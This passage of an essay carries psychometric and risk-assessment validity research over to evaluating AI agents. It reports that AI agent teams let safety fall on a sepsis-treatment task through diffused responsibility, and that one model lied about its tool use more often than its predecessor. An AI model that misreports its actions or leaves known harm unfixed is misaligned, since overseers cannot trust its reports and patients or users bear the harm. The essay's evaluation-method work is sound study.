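If an approval check in the software blocks unapproved cancellations, no agent can make one, whatever its disposition. A written rule against them works only if the agent follows it, and models may differ in how reliably they follow rules, especially after a long exchange with a persuasive supplier. Under strict rules, agents might then behave differently because of differences in obedience rather than cooperativeness, and a cooperation test would not measure obedience.

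The company could find out by giving the same agents strict instructions in some negotiations and loose ones in others, then comparing how well the test predicts broken agreements under each. It should make this comparison before relaxing any controls. If no agent breaks an agreement under mandatory approval, the company learns that the approval system works, but it learns very little about which agents would keep their agreements without it.

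## Whether validity found in one setting holds in another

If strict rules can hide differences in disposition, a test that predicts conduct in one workplace may not predict it in another. Personnel psychologists once believed in situational specificity, the doctrine that a test's validity depends on details of the job and the organization that nobody can identify in advance, so every employer had to validate the test for itself. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993), in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods*, describe this as the predominant view for more than 50 years.

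The main evidence that validity depended on the setting was that the same kind of test had a high validity coefficient in one study and a coefficient near zero in another. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter suggested that these differences might not be real. Most of the studies were small, their criteria were unreliable to different degrees, and range restriction was worse in some than in others. All of this would make the results vary even if the test worked equally well everywhere.

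### Two samples of 60

Suppose the cooperation test for the company's negotiating agents has a true validity of .20 in every branch. One branch tests 60 agents that buy packaging and finds a correlation of .08. Another tests 60 agents that buy freight and finds .32. Only the second result is statistically significant, so a manager might conclude that the test works for freight but not for packaging.

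Chance easily produces a gap of this size. The standard error of a correlation is about (1 − ρ²) / √(N − 1), where ρ is the true correlation and N the sample size. Here it is .96 / √59 = .125. About 95% of samples of 60 would give a correlation between -.06 and .43, and about 18% of pairs of samples would differ by .24 or more.

Schmidt and Hunter's validity generalization method builds on this calculation. Researchers take the variance of the correlations across many studies and subtract the variance that sampling error alone would produce. They then allow for differences between the studies in reliability and range restriction. If the company ran many studies of 60 agents and the correlations had a standard deviation of .15, their variance would be .0225. Sampling error would account for .0156 of that, or about 70%. Real differences between branches could contribute at most the remainder,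 which corresponds to a standard deviation of .08.

In a large set of studies of cognitive ability tests, Schmidt and colleagues attributed 82% of the variance to such artifacts, and thought that errors they could not correct for might explain the rest. They also cite two studies in which validity varied about as much between samples from one workplace as it usually does between workplaces, which is hard to explain if differences between workplaces cause the variation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *2007-2008 James McKeen Cattell Fellow Award* citation for Schmidt, these findings led the field to reject situational specificity.

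### The overcorrection dispute

The corrections that made validity look more consistent also made it look higher. Range restriction is direct when an employer selects people on the test score itself. This narrows the spread of scores but leaves two things unchanged: how much average conduct improves with each extra point, and how much conduct varies among people with the same score. It follows that r / √(1 − r²) is U times as large in the unrestricted group, where U is again the wider spread of scores divided by the narrower one. Solving for the correlation in that group gives the formula from the discussion of integrity tests:

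corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

Suppose the company observes a correlation of .20. If it deployed the half of its agents with the highest test scores, U is 1.67 and the corrected correlation is .32. If it instead chose the top half on another measure, such as negotiating skill, that correlates at .50 with the cooperation test, the restriction is indirect. U is then only about 1.09, and the corrected correlation is .22.

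*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had been confusing these two situations for decades. To calculate U, researchers need the spread of scores among applicants, which usually only predictive studies record. Meta-analysts took U from those studies and applied it to all the others, most of which were concurrent studies of employees hired in some other way. Restriction in these concurrent studies was therefore indirect and probably slight.

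If one study in five has a U of 1.67 and the rest have a U of 1.10, an observed validity of .20 should rise to about .24 on average after correction. Applying 1.67 to every study gives .32, which is a third too high. In one European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests, researchers applied a U of 1.61 to every study, although 78% of the studies tested current employees. Together with the correction for unreliable criteria, this raised the average validity from .29 to .62.

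Some values of U were also too high for the studies they came from, because researchers had inferred them from hiring rates as if employers chose applicants by one test alone, which they rarely do. Sackett and colleagues give an example from 174 American colleges, which offered places to 62% of applicants on average. If the colleges had chosen students only by their scores on the SAT admissions test, U would have been 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2.

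The revised estimates for many kinds of test were .10 to .20 lower. The largest changes were for work samples (from .54 to .33), cognitive ability tests (from .51 to .31) and unstructured interviews (from .38 to .19). Sackett and colleagues, who would rather underestimate validity than overestimate it, did not correct for range restriction where they saw no sound basis for doing so.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the claim that range restriction is usually slight in concurrent studies. They argue that the method an employer used for hiring could plausibly correlate at .90 with the test under study, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also think that the correction method Sackett's team used understates restriction. Sackett and colleagues replied that severe restriction can occur in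 concurrent studies but is unlikely to be typical. The highest correlations they had found between different types of selection method were about .50.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) adds that older reviews found similar validities in predictive and concurrent studies, and takes this as a sign that range restriction is similar too. This evidence is indirect, because the two designs also differ in other ways, such as how much reason people have to fake their answers. The paper's stronger point is that range restriction depends on the type of test. Employees' scores vary about 70% as much as applicants' scores on cognitive ability tests, but about 90% as much on personality measures.

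Kulikowski (2023) argues in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that education, interviews and self-selection into jobs sort people by ability even where no employer uses an ability test. This is plausible, but much of the sorting happens before people apply, so it also narrows the range of ability among applicants. The correction for range restriction addresses only the difference in range between applicants and employees.

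Sackett's team is right that one value of U should not be applied to every study. It is less clear that ability tests should go uncorrected, since a ratio of 70% would raise an observed validity of .20 to .28. Unless the employer selected people on the test itself, the correction matters much less for disposition measures, where a ratio of 90% would raise .20 only to .22. The company could avoid the problem by testing every agent it built, including those it never deployed, and calculating U directly.

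### The spread around an average

Even a correct average can mislead an employer if validity differs between settings. Researchers measure these differences with the standard deviation of the corrected validities, after removing the variation they attribute to artifacts. If the validities follow a bell curve, 80% of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the average. The bottom of that range is called the lower 80% credibility value. For integrity tests, the average is .31 and the standard deviation is .20, so the lower value is .31 − 1.28 × .20 = .05, the figure given earlier.

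A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average validity. With enough studies it becomes very narrow, but the credibility interval stays wide if validity really differs between settings.

The method with the highest average validity can be a riskier choice than one whose validity varies less between settings. Structured interviews have an average validity of .42, with a lower credibility value of .18. Questionnaires about applicants' backgrounds, with scoring derived from performance data, average .38, with a lower credibility value of .26. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer might prefer the questionnaires.

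These spreads only partly support situational specificity, because some of the variation comes from grouping different tests under one name, or from differences in how well employers design the tests and what they count as good performance. But Schmidt and Hunter's strongest evidence against it was about cognitive ability tests, and the standard deviation for integrity tests is almost twice the .106 that Schmidt and colleagues found in 1993. A company that buys a disposition test with an average validity of .31 should still check that it works in its own setting.

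### Risk tools in new countries and groups

A tool that estimates the risk of reoffending ranks people and gives each a probability, and either output can become less accurate in a new setting. Suppose researchers build a tool in a country where 20% of released prisoners reoffend, and a country with a rate of 10% adopts it. If the scores separate reoffenders from other released prisoners equally well in both countries, the ranking stays as accurate, but the probabilities are too high in the second country.

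The second country can correct this simply by multiplying the odds in every prediction by .44. The odds of reoffending are .20/.80 = .25 in the first country and .10/.90 = .11 in the second, and .11/.25 = .44. A predicted risk of 50%, which means odds of 1, becomes .44/1.44 = 31%. A predicted risk of 20% becomes 10%.

The Static-99R comes close to this case. It ranked sexual offenders by risk fairly well in Sweden and the Netherlands, but its routine norms appeared to overpredict reconvictions in the small Swedish study.

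The ranking can also get worse, as it did when OxRec moved from Sweden to the Netherlands. Its AUC could have fallen for at least two reasons. Dutch offenders may have been more alike in age, criminal history and other risk factors, which would make them harder to rank even if each factor mattered as much as before. Or some factors may have predicted reoffending less well in the Netherlands, in which case the developers would need to change the weights in the formula.

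A factor could be less predictive in a different legal system. If one country records a conviction where another gives an informal warning, the number of earlier convictions will not mean the same thing in both.

When a tool is used on a new group, the outcome it is used to predict often changes too. For example, the Static-99 was designed for sexual offenders, but its weaker results among discharged psychiatric patients are for violent reoffending. The AUCs of the Level of Service Inventory-Revised also varied between studies. Because those studies were large, chance is less likely to explain the whole difference between them than it was for the company's two branches.

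### A new scaffold as a new setting

For an AI model, the setting changes when a developer changes its tools, the scaffold around it or the number of agents working together. Researchers studying such changes have mostly compared a model's scores or conduct across configurations. They have not yet compared how well a test predicts later conduct in each. Their work still shows whether a result from one configuration can substitute for a result from another.

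In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used four safety tests on six models, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools. In the second, a copy of the model criticized the model's draft answer before the model replied. In the third, the model split the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for the five models that took all four tests.

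| Model | Direct | Steps and tools | Critic | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 comes first in every column, so a developer choosing the safest of these five models would have picked it whichever column they used. The direct scores predict the order of the other four poorly. Llama 4 is last when the models answer directly, but joint second with a critic and second when the task is split. However, the four are within two points of each other with a critic, so their exact order there means little.

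The averages don't show some of these changes. Across all six models, the first two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by an average of only 0.8 points, while splitting the task lowered it by 7.3 points. But on the sycophancy test, splitting the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Part of the drop in scores when tasks were split probably occurred because the new scaffold changed what the test measured, not because the models behaved differently. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the separate parts rarely included the answer options. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed scores on the same safety items by about 5 to 20 points.

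Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, tested a smaller change, to the system prompt. The Oxford team gave three models medical, legal and technical questions under four prompts, producing 180 transcripts. One was a plain chatbot prompt, and the other three told the model to ask for missing information, to propose a plan first, or to help the user check the answer. Two raters who didn't know which prompt the model had received scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how much it helped the user verify the answer. These are the averages for the questions that left out important details.

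| Model | Plain | Ask first | Plan first | Help user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A developer who tested only with the plain prompt would have picked Llama 4 Scout, but Claude Opus 4.7 was much better when the prompt asked for help with checking. Each average comes from only 12 replies, and the checking prompt requested the behavior that the raters scored. The result may therefore show how well each model follows that instruction rather than how open it generally is about uncertainty.

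Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that tests of a model alone cannot establish how a deployed system will behave, because its behavior also depends on the scaffold and the circumstances of use. This is true, but a test can be useful without being conclusive. Hiring tests can't establish how people will behave at work either, and employers still benefit from a correlation of .30. Developers need to know how strongly test results correlate between configurations, and three models are far too few to estimate this.

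### From one agent to a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 12 consulting and software tasks, teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but kept less closely to ethical standards. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looked for the cause by comparing one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

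In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at $1,000 per patient or less, but they could not do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. In the other task, they built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how the average team differed from the average single agent, in percentage points.

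| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | -59 | -3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | -36 | -12 to -17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | -35 | -12 to -17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | -5 | -12 to -17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -1 | -12 to -17 |

OxRec's developers lowered its predictions, but a developer could not make a similar adjustment here by subtracting one number from every single-agent score, because the models lost different numbers of points. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview would have needed a single-agent lead of about 58 points over Sonnet 4.6 for a team of its agents to outscore a team of Sonnet 4.6 agents. A small loss on one task also does not predict a small loss on the other, since Mythos Preview had the largest loss on sepsis and the smallest on news.

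Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in teams kept to their own parts of the program, were less likely to test the whole, and were less likely to fix harm when they noticed it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher when the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The AI model that labelled these behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same explanation fit the results consistently for only one model.

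Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. Combining a written safety specification with a designated safety lead who could change any part of the program worked most reliably. Validity may therefore depend on how a team divides responsibility as well as on how many agents it has. This would fit Gringras's results, in which adding a critic that saw the whole answer made little difference on average.

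The size of the team effect is less certain outside these tasks. The researchers chose the two software tasks because earlier work had found a gap there, and all five models come from Anthropic. In a further test on consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most other models. A lower safety score doesn't always mean a worse decision, because teams that missed more sepsis cases also spent less.

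The company with the negotiating agents should therefore not assume that a test of single agents will predict what teams do. If one agent negotiates, another schedules deliveries and a third approves payments, the team could break an agreement without any agent deciding to. The company could give the cooperation test to whole teams and compare its validity for teams and for single agents. It would need much larger samples than the two branches had. If validity were .30 for single agents and .10 for teams, the company would need about 360 single agents and 360 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

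## How prediction weakens with time and when risk must be reassessed

A test result can go out of date even if the agents stay in the same setting. Suppose the company's cooperation test correlates at .30 with how well agents keep agreements in their first month. By the sixth month, the agents that were most reliable at first may no longer be, and the test's correlation with performance in that month will then be lower. Psychologists call a performance measure a dynamic criterion when people's rank order on it changes over time.

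### The simplex pattern

Rank orders tend to change gradually, so people's performance in one month is more like their performance the next month than a year later. Correlations between months therefore fall as the months get further apart, a pattern called a simplex. If neighboring months correlate at .90, a perfect simplex looks like this.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
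| Month 1 | 1 | .90 | .81 | .73 |
| Month 2 | .90 | 1 | .90 | .81 |
| Month 3 | .81 | .90 | 1 | .90 |
| Month 4 | .73 | .81 | .90 | 1 |

To see what this does to a test, treat an agent's standing each month as .90 times its standing the month before, plus new influences that have nothing to do with the test score. The test then loses a tenth of its correlation every month, and after k months

correlation = .30 × .90^k.

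That gives .27 after one month, .18 after five and .08 after twelve.

Employees change much more slowly than these invented agents, whose performance in one month would correlate at only .28 with their performance a year later. *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis of job performance, found one-year correlations of .67 to .85. The correlations fell as the interval grew but leveled off above zero, so part of what makes someone a good or bad worker seems to last. If half of the company's .30 came from a permanent tendency, the correlation after five months would be .15 + .15 × .90^5 = .24, and it would never fall below .15.

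### The dispute over decay

In 1985 Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander reanalyzed the evidence for dynamic criteria and saw little sign of real change. They thought the apparent declines in validity could be statistical artifacts. For example, if everyone approaches the maximum performance score as they gain experience, the spread of performance narrows and its correlation with test scores drops, even if nobody changes rank.

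*Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) tested whether prediction weakens with time by collecting studies that had measured performance at least three times. In 44 of 54 sequences of validity coefficients, the test predicted later performance less well than earlier performance. The average drop from the first measurement to the last was .15. Where the data allowed a correction for changes in spread or reliability, it usually made the decline steeper. If those changes explained the decline, correcting for them should have made it shallower. In the sequences that could be corrected for both, the median drop was .29.

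The larger figure is doubtful. Most studies did not report the reliability of performance, so Hulin and colleagues estimated it from the correlation between neighboring trials. This method treats any real change between two trials as measurement error. If people change rank most while still learning, the correction inflates early validities more than late ones and exaggerates the decline.

Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, objected that few of the studies compared a selection test with later performance in a real workplace. They added that requiring three measurements had excluded much relevant data. The studies lasted from eight minutes to nearly 22 years, and many used laboratory tasks such as tracking a moving target by hand. So there is good evidence that validity falls while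 people learn a task, but employers can't use it to estimate how fast a hiring test loses its value.

### Changing people and changing tasks

Validity could decline because people change. Practice improves some people's abilities more than others', so scores from before they were hired become less accurate over time. Validity could also decline because the task changes, if experienced workers need different abilities from beginners. Giving people the same test again should restore its accuracy if they have changed, but if the work has changed, the employer needs a different test.

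Hulin and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Dunham in which people took tests before and after practicing a tracking task. The later scores matched final performance better than the earlier scores did, so people had changed. But the later scores still matched final performance less well than the earlier scores had matched initial performance, so changes in people did not explain the whole decline in predictive accuracy.

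*Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks* (Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues, 2018) used up to four years of high school students' ability scores and all four years of their college grades. It compared how well old and recent scores predicted the same year's grades, and how well the same scores predicted grades in different years. The age of the scores made only a modest difference, while changes in what determined good grades weakened prediction much more. Because the study covers years, it is a better guide for employers than Dunham's, which lasted an hour or two.

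Both studies used ability tests, and there is little direct evidence on whether disposition measures lose predictive power at the same rate. The closest comparison is with criminal risk tools, which score people's past conduct, attitudes and circumstances. Ogonah and colleagues found no difference in AUC between follow-ups of up to a year, one to five years, and more than five years. The Static-99R also ranked Swedish offenders fairly well over 20 years. But long follow-ups include the offenses people committed soon after release, so AUC can stay steady even if the tools predict later offenses less well.

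In *Does Reassessment of Risk Improve Predictions?*, Viljoen, Gray and colleagues avoided this problem by following 156 young people on probation and counting offenses separately for months 0 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 12 and 12 to 24. Two risk tools for adolescents predicted offenses about equally well in each period. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a disposition measure must lose accuracy within two years.

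### Static, dynamic and causal risk factors

Whether a risk score goes out of date depends partly on which factors it uses. Static risk factors, such as past convictions, can't improve, but dynamic factors can change. Researchers divide dynamic factors into stable ones, such as poor impulse control, which change over months or years, and acute ones, such as drunkenness or access to potential victims, which can change within days or even minutes. *Dynamic Predictors Of Sexual Recidivism* recommends static factors for judging long-term risk and acute ones for judging when someone might reoffend.

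A factor that changes isn't necessarily worth tracking. Howard and Dixon (2013), in *Identifying change in the likelihood of violent recidivism*, call a factor causal if it correlates with reoffending, comes before it, and can change, and if the likelihood of reoffending changes when the factor does. They applied these conditions to a violence risk score used by the probation service in England and Wales, which gives up to 60 points for static factors and 40 for dynamic ones. Changes in housing, employment, alcohol misuse, temper control and attitudes all predicted violence. Changes in whether offenders recognized the impact of their crimes did not, although a probation officer might well see this recognition as progress.

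A factor can meet these four conditions without causing offending in the ordinary sense. A man who relapses into heavy drinking may lose his home and then assault someone. His housing score would change before the assault, but finding him a new home might not have prevented it. To show that a factor is a cause, researchers would have to change it deliberately and see whether offending changed too.

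### How much a new assessment adds

Howard and Dixon's test of reassessment, with 196,493 cases, is the largest described here. They measured accuracy with the concordance index, or C, which is similar to the AUC but also accounts for how soon people reoffend. Using the latest score instead of the first raised C by .0048 for violence in general and by .0082 for homicide and wounding. For violence in general, that is about 48 more pairs of people ranked correctly in every 10,000. The gain may be small partly because officers often recorded no change. Within a year, only 58% of offenders had a reassessment in which any of the 62 dynamic items changed.

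In *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, Lee, Babchishin and colleagues found larger gains for a tool designed to detect rapid change. They studied two scales for men convicted of sexual offenses. ACUTE-2007 has seven items, such as access to victims, and takes an officer five to ten minutes to score. STABLE-2007 has 13 items on more lasting problems and requires an interview. The table shows C for reoffending within 180 days of an assessment in the larger of their two samples, 4,221 men on supervision in British Columbia.

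| Scale | Outcome | First score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACUTE-2007 | Sexual | .626 | .671 |
| ACUTE-2007 | Violent | .634 | .666 |
| ACUTE-2007 | Any | .678 | .708 |
| STABLE-2007 | Sexual | .686 | .701 |
| STABLE-2007 | Violent | .647 | .657 |
| STABLE-2007 | Any | .693 | .696 |

Rescoring the acute scale improved prediction by .03 to .05, and rescoring the stable scale improved it by no more than .015. The first scores still predicted reoffending. Lee and colleagues therefore weigh accuracy against the resources rescoring takes, and support rescoring the acute scale at every meeting or at least every 30 days, and the stable scale every six months or after a major change, such as the end of a treatment program.

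Some of this improvement may not reflect better prediction. The officer who scores a man also supervises him, and may raise his score after noticing the first signs of an offense already under way. A higher score may also lead to closer supervision, which uncovers more violations. This would most affect the "any" outcome, which includes breaches of supervision conditions.

*Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism* (Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 68,667 assessments of 3,421 people on parole in New Zealand. Adding the latest scores to the first scores improved the prediction of recidivism, and the latest scores also predicted it better than an average of the earlier scores. If people had not really changed, the average should have done better, because averaging reduces measurement error.

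Viljoen and colleagues got the opposite result when their research assistants reassessed young people every three months for a year. The new scores predicted offending no better than the first ones, and changes in a young person's score didn't predict changes in offending. The researchers suggest that ordinary probation may produce little real change in so short a time, or that the tools may fail to detect it. The study also had only 156 people, too few to detect a gain as small as the one in England and Wales.

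A separate issue is whether it helps to know how a person's score has changed once the latest score is known. Howard and Dixon used a statistical model that can answer this. Leaving out the terms that don't matter here, it has the form

log of relative risk = b × first score + c × (latest score − first score).

If b and c are equal, the first score cancels out and only the latest score matters. For violence in general, b and c were very similar, so a man whose score had fallen to 40 was about as risky as one whose score had always been 40. For homicide and wounding, c was larger than b, so of two men with the same latest score, the one whose score had risen was at greater risk of committing them. The estimates for these crimes are less precise because the crimes are rare.

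Studies that compare people with the same starting point can't show whether a change in risk predicts reoffending any better than the latest score alone. *Does Change in Risk Matter?* tracked 64,716 people under federal supervision in the United States. Those who moved to a lower risk category generally reoffended less than people who had started in the same category and stayed there. But the people who moved also had lower scores at their latest assessment, which could explain the whole difference.

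### Years without an offense

Time alone can lower the estimated risk, even without a new assessment. Stone, Lloyd and colleagues (2023) note that the risk of reoffending declines the longer people have been out of prison, and Lee and colleagues expect the same for men convicted of sexual offenses who remain offense-free.

The average risk among people with clean records can fall over time even if no individual changes. Suppose half of a group has a 10% chance of offending each year and the other half has a 1% chance, so the average is 5.5%. After ten years, 35% of the riskier half and 90% of the safer half will still have clean records. The riskier people will then make up only 28% of those with clean records, whose average risk will be 3.5% a year. Aging or a steadier life would lower it further.

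The calculation assumes that the police detect every offender. If they caught only half of those who offended each year, more of the riskier people would still have clean records after ten years, and the real risk in this group would be 4.5%.

For the company's agents, the number of agreements kept despite a better offer matters more than the number of years without a breach.

### When to retest an AI model

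A person's abilities and habits change with age and experience, whereas an AI model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it responds) stay the same until a developer changes them. A test of a model with fixed weights can still go out of date, because the model's instructions, tools, memory and users can all change.

New tools or duties correspond to a change in the task, so the company may need new test items to cover the new work. Memory is more like a change in the person, so the company should test an agent with its accumulated memory in place.

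Updating a model's weights can make it, in effect, a new test subject. GPT-5.4 lied about its use of tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, another version of the same product. The old model's scores and clean record come from a different model, though they may still suggest what to expect from its successor, much as a man's record might suggest what to expect from his brother.

The company can also identify causal factors more easily than a probation service can. It could make two copies of an agent, change only the memory or only the instructions in one of them, and give both the same negotiations. If the copies broke agreements at different rates over many runs, the change would be the cause.

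The following list of events that should trigger a retest is reasoning from the human evidence, not a finding about AI models.

| Event | Evidence from people | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A developer replaces or updates the model | None needed: this is closer to hiring someone new | Everything |
| The agent gets new instructions, tools or duties | Changes in what performance required weakened prediction more than old scores did | The new configuration, with items that cover the new work |
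| The agent's memory grows substantially, or someone edits it | Scores from after practice matched late performance better than scores from before | The same test, with the current memory |
| Suppliers, prices or incentives change sharply | Acute factors can change risk within days | Situations that contain the new temptation |
| An agent breaks an agreement or tries to | Past offenses are a standard risk factor | That agent and others with the same setup |
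| The company tries to correct a fault | Lee and colleagues support rescoring after treatment | The fault, using items that played no part in the correction |

The company also needs to retest agents on a regular schedule, because it will not notice some changes. Suppliers might gradually learn which arguments persuade an agent to drop a contract. The company has no reason to copy the intervals of 30 days or six months that suit people on supervision. It could retest a sample of agents every month and compare how well their first and latest scores predict the next month's broken agreements. If the latest scores still predict no better than the first after several months, it can test less often. If both sets of scores are becoming less accurate predictors, the work has probably changed, and the company should revise the test before repeating it.

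## Choosing test items by outcome or by theory

When the company revises its cooperation test, it could choose items in two ways. It could compare the answers of agents that broke agreements with those of agents that kept them, and keep the items on which the two groups differed, regardless of their content. Or it could define cooperativeness first and write items that should reveal it. Psychologists have argued over these two methods since the 1940s, and people who build tests and detectors for AI models now face the same choice.

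### Keying items to an outcome

The first method is empirical criterion keying. A developer gives a large pool of items to people who had a given outcome and people who did not, then keeps and weights the items that the two groups answer differently. The developer then uses these weights, called the key, to score new people and check that the key still separates the groups.

The developers of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) used this method to distinguish psychiatric patients from other people. W. W. Norton's *Personality Tests* describes the MMPI as one of the most widely used personality tests in the world and notes that employers have used it for screening.

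In 1945 the psychologist Paul Meehl defended keying against the complaint that people describe themselves inaccurately. He argued that inaccurate answers can still be useful. If a hypochondriac says he has many headaches, researchers can find out how people who say so differ from others, whether or not he has the headaches. By the same logic, a language model's claim to be cooperative could be false and still be informative, if models that make the claim behave differently from models that don't.

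Actuarial risk scales also select items by outcome, but the items are facts about a person instead of answers to questions. The Static-99R deducts points for older men because older men in earlier samples were reconvicted less often, and an evaluator doesn't need a theory of aging to use the scale.

Employers use keying mostly for biographical data forms, or biodata, which ask applicants about their past, habits and preferences. Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues (1990) describe an unusually careful key for predicting first-line supervisors' performance in *Biographical Data in Employment Selection*. They compared answers to 128 questions with performance ratings for 2,010 supervisors, running six overlapping analyses of each question. They kept a question if its link to the ratings was statistically significant at the 10% level in at least four analyses and they could explain the result in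 terms of the job. They repeated the process in further groups of organizations, using about 10,700 supervisors in total, and kept only the 41 questions that worked in all five groups. The key then predicted performance among about 11,000 other supervisors in 79 organizations.

### Starting from a definition

Ten years after defending keying, Meehl helped to set out the alternative in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). The paper defines a construct as an attribute that people are assumed to have and that their test performance reflects. A developer who starts from a construct first predicts how people with the attribute will behave in various situations, then checks whether the scores fit those predictions.

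In one of their examples, a test correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who claims the test measures proneness to anxiety must also show that scores correlate with other signs of it, such as friends' ratings of tenseness (.45) and muddled thinking after electric shocks (.55). The scores should also be nearly unrelated to social class and career aims, or the test might be measuring academic ambition.

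This work is useful when a tester has to predict what will happen in situations for which there are no data. If the company moves its agents from buying packaging to settling customer complaints, a key built on supplier contracts gives the company no reason to expect the test to keep working, but a well-supported theory of what the test measures might.

Cronbach and Meehl also doubted that the criterion is always more trustworthy than the test. They imagined a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Such a rating may be no better than the test it is supposed to validate. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, but later trusted the test more than the teachers. Keying can therefore be a first step in building a measure of a construct. In 1957 Jane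 Loevinger also asked that the theory explain why the chosen items work and that the items relate to each other as the theory predicts.

### Items that work by chance

Suppose the company writes 200 items that have nothing to do with keeping agreements and tests each one at the 5% level. About 10 will look predictive. If the company combines those 10 into a score and validates it on the same agents, the score will look predictive too.

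The size of this illusion depends on the number of agents. Let each of k chance items correlate at r with the criterion in the keying sample, after reversing the items with negative correlations. The items are otherwise unrelated, but because each one happens to agree with the criterion, they also agree slightly with each other, by about r². The correlation of their sum with the criterion is then

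kr / √(k + k(k − 1)r²).

| Agents in the keying sample | Average r of the 10 chance items | Apparent validity of the score | Validity among new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | .514 | .88 | 0 |
| 100 | .233 | .60 | 0 |
| 1,000 | .074 | .23 | 0 |

Psychologists call the drop in validity from the keying sample to new cases shrinkage. It affects useful items too, because selection favors items that happened to predict better in the sample than they do in general.

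Testing each item in several separate samples, as Rothstein and colleagues did, limits the problem. If all 128 of their questions had been worthless, about 13 would have passed a single test at the 10% level, but almost none would have passed in five separate samples. Predicting each item's direction in advance also helps, since it would rule out about half of the company's 10 chance items.

The number of people per item matters too. *A critical review of empirical and rational strategies for item selection* (Beatty, 2013) compared keying methods using archival data and simulations. Regression with a separate weight for each answer option often beat traditional keys once there were 1.5 to 2 times as many people as items. At that ratio, an AI test with a pool of 200 items would need 300 to 400 agents, and the regression key's validity could still shrink in a new sample.

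A large sample doesn't make up for keying items to a bad criterion. Items keyed to supplier complaints, for example, may miss agents that break agreements without anyone noticing. It is also hard to tell when an item will stop working if nobody can explain why it works. *Applying theory to the black box* (Siver and Christiansen) responds to the charge that keyed biodata is "black box empiricism". In two field studies, the correlates of a keyed scale changed in expected ways, depending partly on how similar the new setting was to the one where it was keyed. A developer can therefore better predict a key's limits, but only after studying what its items measure.

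### The comparison in hiring

Despite these objections, empirically keyed forms have done better in hiring. Sackett and colleagues estimate an average operational validity of .38 for empirically keyed biodata and .22 for rationally keyed biodata, whose developers decide in advance which answers should earn points. The lower 80% credibility values are .26 and .14, so empirical keying also looks better in unfavorable settings.

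The .22 comes from Speer, Tenbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Biodata in Employment Settings*. The .38 combines their result for keyed forms, .40, with .35 from Rothstein and colleagues. Speer and colleagues found a similar gap in 18 studies that scored the same questions both ways, which suggests that better questions don't explain the difference.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. A key fitted to supervisors' ratings can reproduce the raters' biases, which then inflate its measured validity when researchers test it against more ratings of the same kind. Some answers may also result from good performance. One of Rothstein and colleagues' questions asks how much recognition people usually receive for their accomplishments. Supervisors whose bosses already rate them highly may well receive more, and researchers studying current employees can't easily tell whether such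 an answer predicts good performance or results from it.

The keying in this comparison also relied partly on theory. Rothstein and colleagues wrote every question to fit a psychological rationale and rejected results they couldn't explain. Their success supports using outcomes to choose among items that already make sense, when there are thousands of people to test them on.

### Test items for AI models

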